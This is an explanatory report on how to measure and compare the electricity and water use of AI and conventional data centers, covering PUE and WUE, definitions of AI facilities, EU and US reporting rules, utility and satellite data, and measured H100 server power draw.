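# Energy and water use of AI data centers and conventional data centers: how to measure the difference

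## What AI and conventional data centers are, and the units used to compare them

A data center is a building, or a room within one, that houses computer servers and the storage, networking, cooling and power equipment they need. For decades data centers have run websites, email, payment systems and company databases, mostly on ordinary processors. Companies now also build them for artificial intelligence (AI), which depends on accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) that do many calculations in parallel. An AI data center is built or used mainly to train or run AI models, while a conventional data center runs mainly web, storage, business and cloud work. Researchers define the two types differently, and many buildings do both kinds of work.

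AI and conventional data centers both use a lot of electricity, and many use water for cooling. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that all US data centers together used 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024. Councils, utilities and residents mostly see figures like this one, which cover data centers in general, and have to work out whether those figures apply to the building they are considering.

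Industry representatives, citing a 2024 study by a Virginia legislative commission, have told lawmakers that most data centers use no more water than a large office building. Cooley and Shimabuku (2026), in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, collected reported figures for 65 facilities around the world, mainly from Google and Microsoft. These facilities took in between 270 and 3.9 million gallons a day, with a median of 121,000, about 6.7 times the 18,000 gallons of an average large US office building. Both claims could be true, because the industry's is based on a study of one state, while the 65 facilities belong to very large technology companies and are probably large themselves. Neither comparison separates AI facilities from the rest, so a council considering an AI campus could not safely rely on either.

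### Inside the building

Servers are the computers that do the work, and on average they use about 60% of the electricity in a modern data center, according to *Energy demand from AI* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Separate storage systems use about 5%, and the switches and routers that link the machines use up to 5%. Servers, storage and networking together make up the IT load. The rest goes to cooling, losses in the power equipment, and minor items such as lighting. Batteries and backup generators are kept for outages and rarely used.

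Cooling's share of electricity use varies most. The IEA puts it at about 7% in an efficient hyperscale data center, a very large facility run by a single technology company, and at over 30% in less efficient sites that organizations run for themselves. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives a general figure of 40%, with roughly half of all electricity going to IT equipment. A companion briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), has a diagram with a similar half-and-half split, which is typical of computer rooms smaller than 150 square feet, according to a note beneath it. Applying the 40% figure to an efficient hyperscale data center would overstate cooling's share nearly sixfold.

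Operators mount servers in racks, each about the size of a large refrigerator. An ordinary rack holds servers with one or two central processing units (CPUs) each. The Congressional Research Service puts the power of a data center CPU in early 2025 at 150 to 350 watts. An advanced GPU has a maximum power of 350 to 700 watts, and accelerated servers (those with accelerators such as GPUs) commonly hold four or eight. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 servers. At 700 watts each, those GPUs alone would draw about 50 kilowatts (72 × 700 W = 50,400 W), not counting the CPUs, memory and switches. Nvidia's newer chips draw more than 700 watts each.

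Most racks draw far less power than AI racks. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, by Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, operators most often gave 4 to 5 kilowatts as their typical rack, a range that has been the norm for more than a decade. About one in seven operators had at least one rack above 50 kilowatts, and a few had racks above 100. A 100-kilowatt rack draws as much power as 20 to 25 typical ones. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and projects a further fourfold rise by 2027. AI racks also draw power less steadily. Their load can swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second, which is one reason operators are adding batteries.

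Practically all the electricity that enters a rack turns into heat, and the IEA compares the heat output of one AI rack to that of 30 natural gas boilers. In a conventional facility, fans blow chilled air through the servers and the cooling plant moves the heat outdoors. It is hard to cool very dense racks with air, so newer AI facilities bring liquid to the chips. As Ostrovsky (2026) describes in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, coolant flows through metal plates, picks up heat from the servers, and passes it to a separate stream of water, which releases the heat outdoors.

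The coolant itself recirculates, so whether the site consumes much water depends on how it releases the heat outdoors. A cooling tower sheds heat by evaporating water, which the operator must keep replacing. Dry equipment, which works like a car radiator, evaporates none but usually needs more electricity. According to one vendor cited by the Congressional Research Service, water-cooled systems may need as little as half the power of air-cooled ones. A council therefore cannot infer water demand from the words "liquid-cooled" in a planning application, and should ask how the heat leaves the building.

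AI data centers mainly do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training fits a model to very large amounts of data and can keep accelerators near full power for long periods. Inference runs the trained model to answer requests, so its load rises and falls with the number of people using the model.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a building draws electricity, usually measured in megawatts (MW). Energy is the amount it draws over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A 100 MW data center running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 876,000 MWh, or 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh). National totals are given in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to 1,000 GWh, so this site would add 0.876 TWh.

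Few data centers would run at full capacity all year. In an IEA illustration reproduced by the Congressional Research Service, a 100 MW data center averages 55% of its capacity, which lowers its annual use to about 482 GWh. Comparisons with homes need the same correction. EPRI, a US electricity research institute, writes that a single new data center can need 100 to 1,000 MW, or as much as 80,000 to 800,000 average homes, but that ratio holds only if the data center draws full power continuously. At 55% load, a 100 MW site uses as much electricity as about 46,000 homes, based on average US household use of 10,566 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year.

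"100 MW" may mean the IT load that the building can support, or the grid connection that the developer has requested, which also has to cover cooling and a safety margin. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use, on average, only about half of their connection capacity, though they note that this is poorly documented. At that rate, a 100 MW connection would use about 438 GWh a year. Converting a megawatt figure into annual energy therefore requires knowing which capacity it refers to and how heavily the owner expects to use the site.

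### PUE, WUE and the kinds of water use

The industry's standard ratio for electricity is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total facility electricity ÷ IT electricity

The minimum PUE is 1.0, at which all the electricity would reach the IT equipment. If the 100 MW site uses the full 876 GWh in a year and has a PUE of 1.2, its IT equipment uses 730 GWh (876 ÷ 1.2), and cooling, pumps, fans and electrical losses use the other 146 GWh.

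AI facilities tend to do well on this measure. Smith and colleagues model an average PUE of 1.145 for them in 2024, against 1.45 for all US data centers. But PUE covers only overhead, so it doesn't measure how much computing the IT equipment does with its electricity, and it can rise even when a site's total electricity use falls. If the operator of the example site installed servers that needed 10% less electricity and the overhead stayed the same, total use would fall from 876 to 803 GWh while the PUE rose from 1.20 to 1.22. Donnellan and colleagues recommend PUE for following one site over time or spotting trends across large samples, but advise against using it to compare a handful of different sites, because climate and backup requirements affect it too much.

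For water there is a companion ratio, which an industry consortium called The Green Grid introduced in *Water Usage Effectiveness (WUE)*, by Patterson, Azevedo and colleagues (2011):

WUE = liters of water used on site ÷ kilowatt-hours of IT electricity

At a WUE of 0.5, the example site would use 365 million liters of water a year for its 730 million kWh of IT electricity. That is 1 million liters a day, or about 0.26 million US gallons per day (MGD), the unit US water utilities use to state their capacity.

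Water "used" can mean withdrawal, which is all the water a site takes in, or consumption, which is the part it does not return, mostly because it evaporates. Among the 36 facilities for which Cooley and Shimabuku found both figures, the median facility consumed 74% of what it withdrew, while users of US public water supplies as a whole consume about 12%. If the example site's 1 million liters a day is consumption, then at the 74% ratio it withdraws about 1.35 million and returns 0.35 million as wastewater. Operators publish WUE on either basis, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a 2026 summary on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website. The example site could therefore truthfully report a WUE of 0.5 based on consumption or 0.68 based on withdrawal.

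WUE also counts only the water consumed on site. Coal, gas and nuclear plants consume water to generate the electricity that a data center buys, while wind and solar farms consume very little. The IEA's illustrative 100 MW site consumes about 2 million liters a day in total, of which 725,000 are on site, so more than 60% is consumed elsewhere. (The on-site figure matches 100,000 kW × 24 hours × 55% load × 0.55 liters per kWh, which is 726,000 liters.) In the studies that Cooley and Shimabuku review, indirect consumption is higher, at 2.4 to 12 times the on-site amount, which would be about 1.7 to 8.7 million liters a day for the example site. The range is wide partly because power grids differ and partly because some studies also count water used by chip factories.

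Saving water on site often uses more electricity, so a data center can score well on WUE and badly on PUE. Verizon (2026) reports a WUE of 0.00 and a PUE of 1.64 for its data center in Saint-Denis, near Paris. A draft labeling scheme from the European Commission (2026) would grade the two ratios separately, and a PUE of 1.64 would fall in class E on its scale from A to G.

Whether AI or conventional facilities use more also depends on the measure. The market research firm Gartner (2026) expects conventional servers worldwide to use 195 TWh of electricity in 2026 and AI-optimized servers 175 TWh, but in 2027 it expects 200 TWh for conventional servers and 258 TWh for AI-optimized ones. AI facilities have a lower PUE on average, so they need less overhead per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity, even though a single AI campus may use far more electricity than a conventional site nearby. Energy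 use per unit of computing can also fall while the total rises. The IEA finds that the energy for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025. Local utilities have to build for peak use, and Cooley and Shimabuku cite research in which a data center's highest daily water use was 3 to 30 times its average. A site that averages 0.26 MGD might therefore need 0.8 to 8 MGD on its hottest day, while a dry-cooled site using the same amount of electricity needs almost no water.

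## Deciding what counts as an AI data center and finding data on it

A council must decide which data centers count as AI data centers before it can compare a proposed AI campus with the ones it already hosts. Analysts apply the label to buildings, servers, or workloads (the computing jobs that servers run). The choice affects how large AI's share looks and whose records are useful, because utilities meter buildings, market researchers count servers, and only operators know the workloads.

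### Buildings, servers or workloads

Classifying whole buildings suits people who deal with one site. A building has its own grid connection and water supply, so the utility's records already match it, and its total includes cooling and electrical losses. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026) compare whole buildings in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*. They put the typical older data center at 1 to 2 MW or less, and write that new requests to connect AI facilities generally exceed 100 MW and can approach 1,000 MW. Part of that gap comes from age, because they compare buildings put up over decades with projects proposed now, and conventional computing has been moving into larger buildings too.

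Buildings that do both kinds of work are hard to classify. A colocation company may rent one hall to a bank for ordinary servers and the next to an AI startup, with one meter and one cooling plant for both. Suppose a site counts as AI when most of its IT load serves AI. If AI makes up 45% of the load in a 40 MW building, all 40 MW count as conventional. If tenants then replace 4 MW of ordinary servers with accelerated ones, the AI share rises to 55% and all 40 MW count as AI.

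Market research firms track how many accelerators manufacturers ship, so an analyst can estimate a national total without access to individual data centers. However, sales records don't show where the accelerators are installed. Smith and colleagues found no data on how many of the custom chips that Google, Amazon and Meta design for themselves go to other countries. In their main estimate, they count all of these chips as installed in the United States, although Google sells time on its TPUs in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

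An accelerator is also an imperfect sign of AI work. Inference on smaller models, or for services with few users, can run on servers that have only CPUs. GPUs also render graphics, and Smith and colleagues suspect that Omdia, one of the research firms that supply their chip data, includes custom chips that do no AI work. A count of accelerators may therefore be too low or too high, and it is impossible to tell from sales data alone which error is larger.

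Classifying workloads comes closest to what people mean when they ask how much electricity AI uses, because it counts AI jobs on whichever machines run them. A company can do this for its own systems. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google estimated the energy used by a text prompt to its Gemini chatbot. Google included the energy used by the accelerators, the ordinary processors and memory that support them, and the idle machines it keeps in reserve, plus a share of the building's overhead. Outsiders could not repeat the estimate without Google's internal records.

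Even with full records, someone has to decide which jobs count as AI. A search page may show a generated summary above results ranked by an older machine-learning model, and an email service may run both learned spam filters and a tool that drafts replies. Ostrovsky points out that AI also covers systems that forecast the weather, categorize photos and subtitle videos, although most people who talk about AI today mean large language models, the kind behind chatbots. A company that counted its spam filters and search ranking would report using more electricity for AI than one that counted only its chatbot, even if the two ran identical servers.

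A server's use can also change over time. One engineer told Smith and colleagues that machines used for training may later be moved to secondary clusters. The P7100 working group of the IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, is drafting a way to measure AI's environmental impact and intends to separate AI computing from general-purpose computing. The existing international standards for data center metrics, the ISO/IEC 30134 series, do not separate the two.

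### The definitions in use

The IEA uses both a building definition and a server definition. Its "AI-focused data centers" are buildings. In the summary of its April 2026 update, the IEA also uses the term "AI factories" for cutting-edge data centers designed specifically for AI, and it sets no minimum share of AI work for either term. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides from June, uses a third label, "AI-optimised", and contrasts it with "conventional". It is safer to cite IEA figures for AI buildings with their original labels, because the agency may not have defined the three groups identically.

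The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* uses "accelerated servers" as an equipment category, but writers who cite the report do not always keep the label. The European Commission, drawing on the report, refers to accelerated computing, "which is used mainly for AI purposes". Tanner and colleagues describe the IEA's projection of 30% annual growth as a projection for servers used for AI workloads, omitting "mainly" and losing the distinction between a type of machine and a type of work.

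Berkeley Lab's "AI servers" category is broader than accelerated servers. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024) by Shehabi and colleagues also counts machines with two CPUs and no accelerators as AI servers if operators dedicate them to AI. These usually have more memory, better networking and higher-power CPUs than a conventional two-processor server. Smith and colleagues estimate the number of these machines by applying Omdia's ratio of non-accelerated to accelerated AI servers to their own count, and assume that they do only inference. For the same country and year, a Berkeley Lab figure for AI servers should therefore be higher than a figure for accelerated servers, even if both are accurate.

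The lab counts each of the 18 computing units in an Nvidia NVL72 rack as one server. If it counted the whole rack as one server, AI would make up a much smaller share of servers, but its electricity use would be the same.

"Hyperscale" describes who runs a data center and at what scale, though people often use it to mean "AI" in public debate. Berkeley Lab sorts data center space into nine types and defines hyperscale as data centers that companies build to deploy internet services and platforms at massive scale. The definition does not depend on accelerators, and these companies had already grown very large on conventional workloads. The lab estimates that hyperscale and colocation facilities together held 20% of US servers in 2014 and 57% in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out.

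In 2023 the share was 74%. Accelerated servers made up 4.2 million of the 30.9 million servers in US data centers in 2024, or about 14%. If every one of them had stood in a hyperscale or colocation building, roughly four in five of the servers in those buildings would still have had no accelerator. (Their share of the electricity would have been much larger, as the next example shows.)

Berkeley Lab's model cannot be used to estimate how much AI runs in hyperscale buildings, because the lab assumed how AI servers are distributed. The model splits accelerated servers evenly between hyperscale and large colocation sites, and puts 80% of non-accelerated AI servers in hyperscale sites and 20% in large colocation. It assigns no AI servers to banks, universities or hospitals that run their own computer rooms. The 2026 update did not change these assumptions.

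### Three shares from one forecast

In the June 2026 update's forecast for 2030, AI's share is nearly 40%, 84% or 55%, depending on the denominator. All three figures come from the same model run, the lab's reference case.

The smallest figure, about 39%, is AI's share of the total number of servers. Smith and colleagues expect nearly 19 million AI servers and 29.6 million conventional ones. The 84% is AI's share of the electricity that servers use. Dividing each group's share of electricity by its share of servers gives 84 ÷ 39 = 2.15 for AI and 16 ÷ 61 = 0.26 for conventional servers. AI's share of electricity is so much higher because the average AI server uses about eight times as much as the average conventional one.

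The 55% is AI servers' share of all the electricity that data centers use, including storage, networking, cooling and power losses. The lab's average PUE for 2030, 1.36, is enough to reconstruct the rest. For every 100 kWh that enters US data centers:

| Use | kWh | Working |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 55 | the lab's figure |
| Conventional servers | 10.5 | 55 ÷ 0.84 − 55 |
| Storage and networking | 8 | 100 ÷ 1.36 − 65.5 |
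| Cooling, power losses, other overhead | 26.5 | 100 − 100 ÷ 1.36 |

The 55 kWh covers only the AI servers. The last row covers the chillers, pumps and fans that cool them, and the row above it covers the switches that connect them. An estimate of all the electricity that data centers use because of AI has to include a share of both rows.

The lab's average PUE for facilities serving AI equipment in 2030 is 1.136, so overhead adds 7.5 kWh (55 × 0.136) and brings AI's share to about 62%. Networking is harder to assign because the lab does not divide it between AI and other work. It used 4.5% of all data center electricity in 2024, and Smith and colleagues expect that share to stay roughly constant. Assigning all of it to AI, with its overhead, would add another 5 kWh and bring AI's share to nearly 68%.

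The lower figure may be too low. If AI accounts for 7.5 kWh of overhead, 19 kWh is left for the other 18.5 kWh of equipment use, which gives a PUE of about 2. That is high compared with the lab's estimate of 1.45 for all US data centers in 2024. One possible reason is that the PUE of 1.136 applies to sites with efficient liquid cooling, while the model places AI servers without accelerators in ordinary space.

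AI servers' share of the total ranges only from 53% to 59% across the lab's scenarios, which vary how many chips companies install, how long the chips last and how heavily they are used. Including or excluding cooling and networking changes the share by more than that. A quoted share for AI is of little use unless the author says what total they used and what they left out.

Similar figures can also measure different things. In Kauf's slides, electricity use triples between 2025 and 2030 at AI-optimised data centers and rises 40% at conventional ones. Those growth rates match the IEA's totals of 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030 only if the AI-optimised sites' share of the electricity rises from about a third to a little over half. The 2030 share is close to Berkeley Lab's 55%, but it is a global figure for whole buildings, including cooling and any conventional servers inside them.

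### What companies publish

Large technology companies publish annual sustainability reports, which mostly give totals for all their data centers. Tanner and colleagues note that Microsoft's 2025 report gives a 168% rise in energy use since 2020 and lists AI and cloud growth among the reasons its emissions rose, but doesn't break the figures down by service or facility. The 168% covers AI, ordinary cloud customers and everything else the company runs. Meta's 2025 report discusses the difficulty of designing sustainable data centers for AI but gives no energy figures for particular models.

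Some companies publish figures for individual sites. Cooley and Shimabuku collected 65 facility water figures, mainly from Google and Microsoft, and Verizon gives a PUE and a WUE for its building near Paris. Site figures are the best public evidence for a council that wants to know how a particular operator's existing buildings perform. They cover everything in the building, so a rise from one year to the next could come from new accelerators, more conventional servers or, for water, a hot summer.

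A few AI developers publish figures for single models. Mistral AI, a French company, calculated that training its Mistral Large 2 model and running it for 18 months consumed 281,000 cubic meters of water. This figure separates AI from other computing, but it also includes hardware manufacturing. A developer can also train a model in one place and run it in several others, so nobody could use the figure to work out how much water any one town supplied.

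The EU's AI Act may lead to more figures of this type. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which legal analysts interpret as including known or estimated energy consumption. The documentation goes to the EU's AI Office and covers models, so a planning authority could not use it to learn about a particular site.

### The EU's mandatory reporting

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to report on each data center with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a summary by the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), an industry body. It takes 100 to 125 racks at the usual 4 to 5 kW to reach that threshold, but only five at 100 kW, so an AI installation with only a few racks can fall under the rule. The first reports, covering 2023, were due on September 15, 2024, and the second on May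 15, 2025.

According to EUDCA, operators submit a description of the site, indicators for energy and sustainability, indicators for IT equipment, and data traffic. The equipment indicators might help to identify AI sites, but they are compulsory only for equipment installed after June 6, 2024. The scheme uses the submitted figures to calculate PUE, WUE, and one ratio each for reused heat and renewable energy. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2024), operators also report each data center's name, owner and operator, so the database holds data on individual sites. The public sees only totals and averages, on an online dashboard. Operators regard the site figures as trade secrets, and the directive lets them keep these figures out of publication, though they must still submit them.

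The first analysis, the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (July 2025), was written by the consultancy EY and two research institutes. It gives results by country, size and type of data center, but none for AI. Its chart of power density comes closest to identifying AI data centers, because AI equipment uses more power in the same space. Density is only a hint, though, because some scientific computing is also dense, and a building that mixes AI with other computing would have an unremarkable density.

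Many operators did not report. *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe*, by the Green Web Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for a fossil-free internet, puts participation at about 36% of the data centers that the researchers expected. In Ireland, one of Europe's main data center hubs, about one in six reported, and in Czechia none did. The foundation knew of no penalty for not reporting. The averages therefore cover only the operators who reported, who may well be the better-run ones.

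Within that group, larger sites reported lower PUEs and generally higher WUEs. AI sites tend to be large, but these figures don't show that AI data centers use less overhead electricity and more water. The figures cover 2023, and hyperscale buildings full of conventional servers would produce the same pattern, because large operators often cool by evaporation.

The rules are still changing. On September 21, 2026, the European Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), the final version of a labeling draft it had put out for comment in the spring. The regulation would give individual data centers above 500 kW a public label. According to the Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), the scheme covers resource use, reuse of waste heat, on-site clean electricity generation,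 and the ability to adjust demand when the grid is under strain. The article does not list AI among the things covered.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had two months to scrutinize the regulation before it could enter into force. That period ended in late November unless either asked for more time, so anyone who wants to rely on the scheme should first check that the regulation has appeared in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission expects the first labels in 2027 and plans a review by the end of 2028.

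Minimum performance standards are further off. According to *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), from the EU information service ManagEnergy, the public consultation ends on December 14, 2026, and a legislative proposal is planned for the second quarter of 2027. In December 2026, operators therefore must report but have no EU-wide minimum to meet. The labels would let a council or resident look up an individual building for the first time, but not find out whether it does AI work.

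### US federal and state rules

American operators have had to report much less. In April 2026 Tanner and colleagues found that technology companies faced few, if any, requirements to disclose, in a consistent and verifiable form, the energy they use to train models or the water their data centers consume. The Energy Act of 2020 called on the Department of Energy, not operators, to update the national estimate, which is why Berkeley Lab produced its 2024 report. The lab had to work from shipment data, much of it bought from market research firms.

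The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, surveys electric utilities every year and publishes their sales to residential, commercial, industrial and transportation customers. Data centers mostly fall under "commercial", together with offices, shops and schools. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid use EIA figures to show that US electricity demand grew about 1.7% a year between 2020 and 2025, after 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019. The surveys measure this growth well, but an analyst needs another source to attribute it to data centers, and a further one to attribute it to AI. Getting this information from a survey would require asking data center operators directly how much of their IT load is accelerators.

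State reporting rules vary and can change with each legislative session. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made data centers report their water use to their suppliers, and other legislatures have considered similar bills. A state law's usefulness as a data source depends on whether it covers existing buildings or only new ones, whether the figures go to the public or only to a regulator or utility, and whether operators report withdrawal or consumption. If a law requires only a site's total electricity and water use, the figures would still combine AI and conventional work.

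### Utility records

For a single site, utility records come closest to direct measurement. Utilities meter the electricity and water a building takes in, so the figures don't depend on a model or on what the operator chooses to publish. Meter readings can also provide national totals. Ireland's statistics office uses electricity meter readings to compile its data center figures, and Tanner and colleagues cite a 21% share of national demand in 2023 for data centers and other large energy users. Ireland therefore has a good national total even though only about one in six of its data centers reported to the EU.

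When an AI startup and a bank rent halls in the same data center, the utility's meter outside the building records their electricity use together. AI loads can swing sharply within a second, which might reveal that AI is running, but billing meters usually record energy in blocks of 15 minutes to an hour, which averages the swings out. To detect the swings, a utility would need faster instruments at the connection point, and even then a large AI tenant could mask the load patterns of smaller tenants.

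Records of planned sites are much weaker evidence than meter readings. Developers apply for grid connections in several places at once, and Tanner and colleagues cite estimates that they request five to ten times more capacity than they will build. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* recounts that Microsoft argued the utility Georgia Power was overestimating its data center load by including projects that had not yet chosen it as their supplier. Data center operators and federal agencies have also criticized the utility's load forecasting and sought a fuller view of its heavily redacted planning documents.

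A council in this position can require the developer to state in the planning application the expected IT load, the share of it that accelerated servers will draw, and the cooling method. Utility records don't contain the accelerator share, but the developer has to know it to design the cooling.

### Satellite images

Satellite images are useful where operators and utilities disclose nothing. The IEA uses them to track AI factories, and found that their capacity more than tripled in the 18 months before its April 2026 update. Kauf's slides count 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States, 19 of them within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. The IEA also tracks gas-fired power projects next to US data centers, and found that land clearing or construction had started at around a fifth of them, which is a more cautious measure of progress than a list of announcements.

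Epoch AI, the research group Ostrovsky writes for, has an online explorer of satellite images of data centers. One image shows a building on Meta's Prometheus campus with its cooling equipment outlined. The amount of heat this equipment can remove limits the building's IT load. If an analyst counted 60 identical units on a roof, each rated to remove 3 MW of heat, the building could support about 180 MW of IT equipment, or less if some units were spares. Whether the equipment is evaporative or dry also gives a clue about water use.

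An estimate like this gives a site's capacity, but a new site may use far less power than that. The IEA notes that operators fill data centers with servers gradually and often request oversized grid connections at first. Images also go out of date quickly. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days, so an image from a few months earlier could show the site before construction began.

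Satellite images of a data center's roof don't show what is in the racks, so analysts have to identify AI sites from other evidence, such as company announcements or who the tenant is. This method works best for the giant campuses that companies advertise, and it entirely misses accelerators installed in a hall of an older building. Ostrovsky's figure for AI's total power use in mid-2026, tens of gigawatts worldwide, covers computing power wherever it is located, so adding up only the campuses visible from space would give a lower total.

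## Measuring a facility's electricity use

A planning application, or a count of cooling units in a satellite image, gives the maximum power a building can supply to its servers. Annual electricity use is lower than this maximum implies, because servers seldom run at full power. The gap depends largely on whether the servers train AI models, answer AI requests or do conventional work. A meter can measure annual use at a site that is already running, but if the site is only planned or its owner keeps the readings private, an analyst has to base an estimate on the servers.

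### From rated power to average power

Server makers publish a rated power for each server, usually the sum of its components' maximum power. Electricians need that figure to size cables and power supplies safely. Servers rarely if ever draw that much, because the processors, memory and fans would all have to peak at once.

The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* distinguishes several lower levels. Maximum power is the most that a server draws when someone meters it at full computing load. Operational power is its draw during typical work, such as a training run, and idle power is its draw when it is switched on but has nothing to compute. Annual average power combines the working and idle time of a whole year. For accelerated servers, Berkeley Lab calculates it like this:

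operational power = rated power × operational fraction

idle power = rated power × idle fraction

average power = operational power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

The lab sets the operational fraction at 70% and the idle fraction at 20%. A server with a rated power of 10 kW, close to that of a machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, therefore draws 7 kW when working and 2 kW when idle. Its average depends on its job:

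| Job of the 10 kW server | Working | Average power | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 80% utilization | 7 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 | 6.0 kW | 52,560 kWh |
| Inference, 20% utilization | 7 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 | 3.0 kW | 26,280 kWh |
| Inference, 30% utilization and 30% idle power | 7 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.7 | 4.2 kW | 36,792 kWh |

The same machine uses twice as much electricity in training as in inference under the lab's main assumptions. In the 20% inference case, idling accounts for more than half of its electricity use (1.6 kW of the 3.0 kW). Smith and colleagues assume that training used about 35% of the power of US AI servers in 2024 and will use roughly 20% in 2030, so the inference rows describe most AI servers better than the training row. A council that asks a developer for the accelerator share of the IT load should also ask how much of that share will be used for training.

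### The same calculation for a conventional server

Conventional servers handle work that varies all day, so Berkeley Lab places their average power on a straight line between idle and maximum:

average power = idle power + utilization × (maximum power − idle power)

The calculation is the same as for accelerated servers, but with maximum power in place of operational power. For 2023, the lab put the maximum power of an ordinary two-processor server at 600 W and its idle power at 36% of that, or 216 W. On the lab's trend lines, utilization that year was about 17% in companies' own data centers (an average of about 281 W per server), 31% in colocation (335 W) and 48% in hyperscale (400 W). At 400 W, the server uses a fifteenth of the electricity of the training server in the table.

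The lab's 600 W figure is the average from a database that The Green Grid maintains. Industry analysts told the lab that typical new servers peaked at 1 kW or more, and machines in SPEC, a database of benchmark tests, averaged about 750 W. But the SPEC machines had about 150 computing cores per processor, compared with about 50 in The Green Grid's database, and shipment data suggested that most buyers choose processors with around 50. If the lab had used 1 kW, every conventional average above would be two-thirds higher and the gap between AI and conventional servers would look smaller.

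### What researchers measured

The 70% and 20% inputs come from tests on one type of server. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power draw of a single eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory, rated at 10.2 kW. They measured it while the server trained an image classifier and a language model, and then during a stress test that pushed the GPUs and CPUs to their limits at the same time.

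The server drew at most 8.48 kW during the stress test, or 83% of its rated power. With the language model, it drew a median of 7.92 kW, and its GPUs were 93% busy on average. When idle, it drew 1.86 kW, or 18% of its rated power.

The image classifier drew much less power, and the amount depended on how many images the server processed at a time. Median power was 4.68 kW with batches of 512 images and 6.26 kW with batches of 4,096. But the small-batch run took almost 27 hours and used 123 kWh, while the large-batch run took just over five hours and used only 30 kWh, so a low power reading is poor evidence of low energy use.

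Operators can use the gap between rated and measured power to install more machines. Brookhaven designed each rack for five of these servers, or 51 kW at rated power. Six servers at the measured peak would draw 50.9 kW, so Latif and colleagues suggest that each existing rack could take a sixth.

Results from one server in one room may not hold for a large cluster. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines the Brookhaven data with power records that a cloud company, Sustainable Metal Cloud, had submitted to an industry benchmark. The benchmark runs used the same type of server in groups of 1, 8 and 64. Across nine training jobs, average power per server ranged from 4.6 to 7.8 kW. The highest average was 76% of rated power, and the highest single reading was 8.76 kW.

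Newkirk and colleagues also tested the shortcuts that other researchers use to estimate energy use. Multiplying the whole server's rated power by the hours of training gave an average error of 37%, mostly from overestimating. Multiplying only the GPUs' rated power by the hours gave an error of 27%, because this leaves out the CPUs, memory, fans and network links. A statistical model based on the number of calculations per server had an error of about 11%.

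The paper estimates that a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s training a model for 90 days would use 49 GWh, whereas a calculation from rated power gives 68 GWh. Both totals may be slightly high because they include an extra 10% for power conversion losses on top of a PUE of 1.1, which should already include them. This doesn't change the ratio between the totals.

The main weaknesses of this evidence are its age and scale. The largest run used 512 GPUs, while companies train their biggest models on tens of thousands. Every GPU was an H100, which is now being replaced by newer chips that use more power. For future years, the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* varied the operational fraction between 60% and 80%. Smith and colleagues dropped this range in the 2026 update, saying they had reliable data. Most of the servers they model for 2030 contain chips not tested in these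 experiments, so it is safer to keep the range. In the worked example, it gives 5.2 to 6.8 kW for training and 2.8 to 3.2 kW for inference.

### The dispute over idle power

Berkeley Lab's idle fraction of 20% is based on the Brookhaven reading of 18%. Industry experts have since told Smith and colleagues that idle power could reach 50% of rated power in data centers that answer users' requests. They reason that operators change the factory settings to keep servers in a more active state, so that users don't wait while the machines speed up. A hardware architect at a large chip maker supported the 20% figure but could not confirm that it holds once customers install and manage the servers.

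This disagreement matters because, at 20% utilization, an idle fraction of 50% would raise the inference server's average power from 3.0 kW to 5.4 kW, nearly as much as a server draws in training.

Vadari (2026) found in *The Model Parking Tax* that an idle GPU draws more power once a program connects to it. An H100, rated at 700 W, drew about 72 W with no program running. When a program connected, the chip's clock rose to full speed and stayed there, and its draw rose to 122 W although it was doing no work. The size of the model in its memory made no measurable difference. With a program loaded, idle chips drew 17% of rated power on the H100, 23% on the newer B200, 27% on the A100 and 29% on the L40S.

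These figures are for chips alone, and a server has other components. If the idle Brookhaven server had no program loaded, adding Vadari's extra 50 W for each of its eight GPUs would raise its idle power from 1.86 to 2.26 kW, or 22% of its rated power. So a loaded program can explain only a small part of the gap between 20% and 50%. Vadari also found that one software setting removes nearly all of the extra draw, with no measured delay on the H100, so operators could easily lower their idle power.

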